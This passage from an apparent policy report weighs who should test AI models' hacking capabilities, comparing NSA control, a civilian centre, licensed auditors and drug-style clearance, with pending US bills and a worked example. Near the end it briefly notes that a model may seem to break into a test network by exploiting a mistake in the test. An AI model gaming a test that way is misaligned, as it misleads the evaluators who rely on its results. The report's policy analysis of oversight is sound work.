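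In early December, the NSA also publicly warned organisations to move to newer encryption sooner than the companies had expected. This is some evidence against the suspicion that it mainly wanted to exploit the weaknesses, because an agency that only wanted to read other people's messages would have had good reason to stay quiet.

A compulsory first look would still create a conflict of interest. For some period, American codebreakers would know about a weakness while the people relying on the encryption did not. Nobody has shown that the NSA has exploited such a period. The most useful evidence would be the dates when the NSA and the affected users each learned of a weakness, and a record of any spying in between.

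The restrictions could also backfire. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry and independent experts think the restrictions would harm national security. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead. One Reuters source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work once the government classified it.

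VandeHei claims more broadly that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA's scrutiny sometimes slows unreleased ones. If so, the voluntary tests have become something like a secret approval process, and the argument that the NSA only measures capability is much weaker. But VandeHei names no models and attributes the rejections to the administration, not the NSA.

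Even the suspicion of secret control can deter customers and make developers less cooperative. A bank in Germany might reasonably wonder what the NSA did with a model during the weeks before the bank could buy it. A developer might offer fewer models for testing if it thought that a poor relationship with the agency would affect the result. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which U.S. senators wrote in August about the June export controls, warned that even justified interventions can cause wider harm if the standards are "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable". The controls had lasted 18 days, and the negotiations took place out of public view. There is no good public estimate of how many customers such episodes have driven away or how much they have reduced cooperation.

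### Who decides whether to fix a software flaw?

The government already has a procedure for one of the NSA's conflicts of interest. When an agency discovers a flaw in a product, it can tell the maker, who can then repair it, or keep the flaw for spying. The decision goes through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process ("equities" here means competing interests). Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, it works like this:

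1. The agency submits the flaw, if it is new and not publicly known, to a secretariat run by the NSA.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies. They have five working days to say whether the flaw affects their interests and whether they agree with the recommendation to disclose or keep it.
3. If they disagree, their experts discuss it.
4. A board of officials from about ten departments and agencies tries to reach a consensus, and otherwise votes. Its members include the Treasury, State, Commerce and Defense departments. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
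5. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the maker, within seven working days where possible.

The board considers how many people use the product, how easily others could discover or exploit the flaw, and how much intelligence it could provide. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

The NSA has kept some software flaws secret and disclosed others. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows, for more than five years. The agency warned Microsoft only after someone stole the tool. Attackers then used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. In January 2020, the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates and took public credit for the discovery.

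The process gives the NSA less control over flaws than the executive order gives it over models. Other departments vote on a flaw, while the NSA's director only has to consult them before deciding whether a model is covered. If the agency's interests justify a vote on flaws, they are also a reason for a vote on models.

It is less clear whether the process can handle flaws that AI models discover. The government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, according to the first public count, which the journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025. The count did not include how many it kept. According to Breaking Defense, models like Mythos can discover thousands, so the board may not be able to consider each one. Under the charter, agreements with private partners can also restrict what the government discloses, so an agreement with an AI developer could delay a disclosure even if nobody at the NSA wanted to keep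 the flaw.

The executive order created a separate clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing flaws. The Treasury leads it in consultation with the NSA and other agencies, but the order does not explain how the clearinghouse's work fits with the older process.

### Should the NSA's defenders be separate from its spies?

In December 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, a presidential review group recommended making the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, a separate agency within the Defense Department. The group's five members included a former deputy director of the CIA and a former White House counterterrorism chief. They reasoned that spies who have found a way into a system may be reluctant to let anyone close it. They also thought companies would trust a purely defensive agency more.

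The group also wanted different people to head the NSA and Cyber Command. President Obama kept one person in charge of both and left the defensive arm inside the NSA.

In 2016 the NSA moved away from separation when its director, Admiral Michael Rogers, merged the spying and defensive directorates into a single operations directorate. Rogers argued that the two sides needed each other's skills and that the agency had built "walls of granite" between them. He had a point, since someone who knows how to break into a network usually has useful advice about protecting it. But although the merger dealt with slow cooperation, it did not resolve the conflict of interest.

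The agency partly reversed itself in 2019, when it opened a new Cybersecurity Directorate. According to Rudd's answers to the senators, the directorate includes the AI Security Center, which studies threats to AI systems and works with industry. If the center tests the models, the testers will be somewhat separate from the spies. But both report to the same director, who makes the decision under the order.

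The public record does not show whether the merger made the NSA keep more flaws secret, because the government has never published comparable figures from before and after 2016.

### What about Britain's arrangement?

Britain also keeps spying and cyber defence in one agency. The National Cyber Security Centre opened in October 2016 as part of GCHQ. It can use GCHQ's secret knowledge, but it has its own name and chief executive and gives most of its advice in public.

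In 2018, GCHQ described its procedure for handling software flaws. The default is to disclose them, as in the United States. The chair of the board that decides usually comes from the National Cyber Security Centre, and the Centre's chief executive chairs the committee above it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a judge-led watchdog, oversees the process. Defenders therefore have more formal influence than in a system where the NSA runs the secretariat, but fewer departments outside the intelligence agency take part.

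The Centre has also helped to judge technology in public. Its chief executive chaired the board overseeing a laboratory that examined telecoms equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. In 2019 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term security risks. The report shows that an intelligence agency can publish a critical and fairly detailed judgement without revealing its secrets. But GCHQ had little reason to be lenient towards Huawei, so this was an easier test of its independence than judging a model it wanted to use would be.

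For AI models, Britain gave the job of judging to UK AISI and left GCHQ and the Centre to advise.

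## Which arrangement for testing cyber capabilities do the cases support?

The cases best support a civilian agency that has its own statute, employs its own hackers and decides which models count as dangerous. The NSA would contribute secret test tasks and run some of the tests, but it would not set or apply the threshold. No bill before Congress in late 2026 would do all of this.

The main alternatives are based on the systems for weapons, cryptography and medicines. Congress could leave the tests with the NSA and have an independent body oversee them. It could have the government license private laboratories to run them. Or it could have one body clear each model for sale and let every agency decide whether to use it.

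### What have people proposed?

Putting an overseer above the NSA would require the least new administrative structure, because Executive Order 14409 already has the NSA testing models, but none of the main proposals would do this. Congress would have to create the overseeing office, which would approve the test plans, see the raw results and report to Congress in its own words.

The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) is the most modest civilian proposal. It would write CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it inside NIST, with $20 million a year. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, would also let the centre run classified tests. Its director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This access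 would address one of CAISI's problems in 2026, when the White House reportedly kept it out of interagency meetings.

Testing would stay voluntary, however. The director could choose not to publish results, and would need a company's consent to publish information it had supplied. The bill also bars any government from using that information to regulate the company's related activities. Companies would be more willing to cooperate on those terms, but the Commerce Department might have to ignore its best evidence about a dangerous model. The law would also expire after five years, so opponents could wait for the office to lapse instead of winning the vote in Congress that is usually needed to abolish an office created by statute.

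The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, has published two more ambitious designs. Its *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a "CAISI+" with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. Its director would be the President's principal adviser on AI risks, and GAO would review it after three years. Much of the set-up money would go to a computing facility cut off from the internet and secure enough to keep a hostile state from stealing a model's weights.

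The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* describes the other design, a research centre that a private organisation would run for the Commerce Department under a long-term contract. The centre could pay staff more than the civil service does, but recent centres of this type took about 18 months to set up. Because it would depend on a contract, the government could also end its work at short notice. Hegseth gave the Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs such centres for the Pentagon, seven days' notice when he ended its work for DOT&E.

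In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act, which combined a civilian agency, CAISI, with private auditors. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, CAISI would get $100 million a year for three years and would license the auditors. Her office argued that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

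Transformer reports that a clause overriding state laws cost the draft the support of most Democrats. In July the two representatives introduced the part on frontier models separately, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the audits would work like this:

1. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security licenses the auditors. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and has to show that it is independent of the AI industry.
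2. A company hires a licensed auditor if, over three years, it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The auditor gets continuing access to the company's staff, records and systems.
3. At least every six months, the auditor reports to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company has to publish a redacted version within 30 days.
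4. If the auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. Catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
5. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, with written reasons. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement.

A company could still release a model without waiting for its auditor, so the bill creates an emergency brake and not a gate.

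Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, is weaker. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and that companies could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) reports that evaluators could certify themselves. To block a model, the department would have to convince a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators.

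Anthropic's wish to involve a judge is understandable after June's export controls. But its draft bill would require the court to consider the harm from blocking a model, and one critic pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model available. Safety advocates objected strongly, and Anthropic promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

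Illinois already has an audit law, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with laws in California and New York on safety frameworks and incident reports. Hashim notes that both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override the Illinois law, so it may never have much effect. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a requirement for independent tests of the most capable models, but the House version of the bill lacks it, and negotiators have until 5 January 2027 to agree (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

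The medical arrangement has the least support. Kevin Hassett suggested something like it in May, and the White House quickly backed away. The closest current plan is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026). He outlines a law with risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of development, which would also let the government block risky training. He also wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily. His plan is not a bill, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that it met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

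None of the federal proposals was close to becoming law. The House Science Committee advanced H.R. 9363 on 25 June, a week after it was introduced (American Institute of Physics, 2026, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*). It was one of 11 AI bills to clear a committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audits in September (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). But LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action on the bill since the House referred it to two committees in July. Both bills will lapse if they are not enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

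### One model, four arrangements

Suppose an American company finishes a model called Plover on 1 March and wants to start selling it on 1 April. Plover is good at breaking into networks, and the NSA wants to use it. The table follows the closest law or bill for each arrangement: the weapons statutes combined with the executive order; H.R. 9363; the FRONTIER Act; and the rules for drugs.

| | NSA with an overseer | Civilian centre | Licensed auditors | Clearance, then each agency's choice |
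| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sees Plover first? | The NSA | The centre, if the company agrees | The auditor that the company hired | The clearing body |
| Who sets the threshold? | The NSA, in a test plan that the overseer must approve | The centre, after consulting the security agencies | The company, within Commerce's rules; the auditor judges whether it is adequate | The clearing body; an agency can be stricter about its own use |
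| What if testers disagree? | Congress gets both evaluations, but the NSA's decision stands | The centre can take its view to the National Security Council | Commerce can order another assessment | The clearing body decides whether the company may sell |
| What is published? | An unclassified summary | What the director chooses, within the limits of company consent | A redacted report | The decision and the reasons |
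| How long does it take? | Up to 30 days | As long as the company allows | Release does not wait; reports come at least every six months | Six to ten months at the FDA's traditional pace |

The bills should address disagreement between testers more fully, because honest teams will often disagree. Suppose Plover would break into the test network in 60 percent of attempts over the long run, and the threshold is success in at least half. Two teams use identical methods and make ten attempts each. Each has a 17 percent chance of seeing four or fewer successes, which would put Plover below the threshold. The chance that they reach opposite conclusions is therefore 2 × 0.17 × 0.83, or about 28 percent. With 40 attempts each, it falls to about 14 percent.

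When the teams disagree, they should pool their results and run more attempts before anyone appeals to the White House. A typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra on UK AISI's hardest network cost $168, so 40 attempts at that price would cost less than $7,000. More attempts won't help if the teams disagree because one allowed a larger computing budget. Whoever sets the threshold should also set that budget.

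### How do the arrangements compare?

The NSA has the most expertise in hacking, and its arrangement could start soonest because the tests already exist. An overseer would make it harder for the agency to hide a biased judgement. But DOT&E often improved tests without changing the Pentagon's decision, as with the M1A2 tank. An overseer inside the Defense Department would also answer to the same secretary as the NSA, and Hegseth showed how quickly a secretary can shrink such an office. If Congress chooses this arrangement, it should put the overseer outside the department.

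A civilian centre has no use of its own for a hacking model, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. It would still need enough expertise to disagree with the NSA, which NIST lacked when it accepted Dual_EC_DRBG. H.R. 9363 looks too small to provide that expertise. It would exempt at most 15 experts from the usual rules on hiring and pay, and its $20 million is less than a third of the Federation of American Scientists' lowest estimate for running CAISI+. According to Transformer, lawmakers tried to raise the sum, but a House rule capped it.

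Licensed auditors would have the best access to the companies. The FRONTIER Act gives them a legal right to unredacted records and covers models that a company uses only internally, while CAISI and the NSA need the company's consent. Amodei's evaluators would go further, since they could watch a model develop. But evaluators who work so closely with a developer may gradually adopt its assumptions, a problem also seen in the checking of Space Shuttle software.

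Money is a bigger problem for the auditors. The company would choose its auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects auditors under Anthropic's draft to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Licensing should limit this, because the Under Secretary has to revoke an auditor's licence if it loses its independence, or if models it verified prove unacceptably risky and it gave no warning. This threat matters more because the bill protects auditors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. The Under Secretary could further reduce the conflict of interest by assigning auditors to companies.

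Private auditors' tests might also be easier than the NSA's, because the NSA is unlikely to give a commercial laboratory its best unpublished software flaws. A civilian centre could use such material if its staff had clearances and a secure facility. It would also need the facility to hold the weights of an unreleased model safely.

The medical arrangement has the strictest approval requirement, and it would still let the NSA refuse a model that the clearing body had approved. It would also handle cases where the NSA urgently wants a model that nobody has cleared, for which the Pentagon's 2017 compromise with the FDA is a good precedent. But a six-month review would be useless for Plover, since Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 after three months.

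How well the testing withstands pressure depends less on which of the four arrangements Congress chooses than on what it writes into the statute. Under the FRONTIER Act, private auditors would not be subject to government layoffs, and GAO would report every year on whether they were independent of the industry. But the Commerce Secretary, whom the President can dismiss, would make the final decision.

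### Which lessons transfer?

The most important lesson is that no agency with an interest in the result should control the standard. The NSA can suggest tasks for the test, but the civilian centre should know where each task came from and have its own experts check it. The centre should also set the threshold before anyone tests a particular model, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the score.

The FRONTIER Act only partly meets this condition. It keeps the NSA out of setting the standard, but each company would write its own risk thresholds and each auditor would propose its own benchmarks, so the results for two companies might not be comparable. The bill also covers only models trained with more than about 10²⁶ calculations, and the Under Secretary may raise that figure but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, some models that are good at hacking could fall below it.

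A duty to report would also suit the testing of cyber capabilities. Congress should receive the same assessment as the White House, with the secret parts in a classified annex. H.R. 9363 requires an annual report on the centre's budget, goals and staffing, and on new capabilities that might affect national security, but it does not require the results for each model. The FRONTIER Act's annual report to Congress on safety incidents would contain only anonymous, aggregated information. With either report, legislators could struggle to tell whether someone had suppressed an inconvenient result.

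The weaker form of gate that Congress uses for weapons is also worth copying. A company would wait to sell a model until the testers had reported or 30 days had passed, whichever came first. This would not require agreement on how dangerous is too dangerous, and a slow tester could not hold up a model indefinitely. The obvious way to defeat such a gate is to deprive the tester of the resources it needs to meet its deadlines, so the centre should have to report every missed deadline to Congress. For the rare model that is too dangerous to sell, the government would need something like the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders.

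Under these rules, the company would give Plover to the civilian centre on 1 March. NSA staff would test it alongside the centre's own, using a threshold the centre had already set. If the two groups disagreed, they would run more attempts, and the centre would decide and record the NSA's objections. Congress would have the report by 31 March, and the company could start selling Plover on 1 April, as planned. The NSA would decide separately whether to use the model.

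### Which lessons may not transfer?

A single certificate for a fixed product is a poor fit for AI models, because an AI company may change its model or tools every few weeks. Cryptographic validation has trouble accommodating even security patches. Fully reviewing an AI model after each change would either stop the changes or overwhelm the testers.

Continuing assessment makes more sense. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor would have seven days to file a new report after determining that new capabilities had undermined an earlier finding. An emergency order against a model would normally also apply to modified versions, so a company couldn't avoid it by training the model a little more. Open-weight models are an exception, because testers have to find any problem before release.

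The buyer's power over the developer may also not transfer to AI. The Pentagon is often the only customer for a weapon, so it can insist on test units and refuse to pay for the next batch. The Navy has similar power over the companies that build its reactors. The NSA is only one of a great many customers for a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, which can reject its terms and sell to everyone else. Testers of AI models therefore need a legal right to access, which the executive order does not provide. The government can threaten export controls instead, but then access depends on developers' fear of an unpredictable penalty.

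### Would a gate slow defenders?

A gate would delay some defenders, and the delay does more harm if attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. In UK AISI's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the American model Mythos 5 about four months after Mythos 5 appeared. If that gap is typical, a 30-day wait would use up about a quarter of the time American defenders have before an open-weight rival appears.

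This is a good argument for a short gate with exceptions rather than no gate. The wait could apply only to general sale, so that companies maintaining important software could start using the model at once to find and repair flaws, with a head start on most attackers. A small hospital would have to wait for the model, but it probably depends more on its suppliers' repairs than on its own search for flaws. The FRONTIER Act allows a similar distinction in emergencies, since an order can restrict particular users or purposes instead of the whole model.

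### Are there enough testers to divide between agencies?

The shortage of testers is a more serious objection. CAISI, the NSA, the AI companies and the private auditors would all recruit from the same small group of experts. Demand for these experts is also growing. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. If Congress created several complete testing programmes, each might have too few experts to find much.

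But separating the decision from the tests does not require two complete testing programmes. In the 1990s, DOT&E was able to improve many tests with a small staff because the services ran them. A civilian centre could likewise let the NSA run the most specialised tests, as long as the centre approved the plan, received all the records and repeated a sample of the runs itself.

The computing for those repeats is cheap, but the centre would also need people who can read a long transcript and tell whether the model really broke in or just exploited a mistake in the test. Their time is expensive, and $20 million a year may not pay for enough of them to check the NSA's conclusions.
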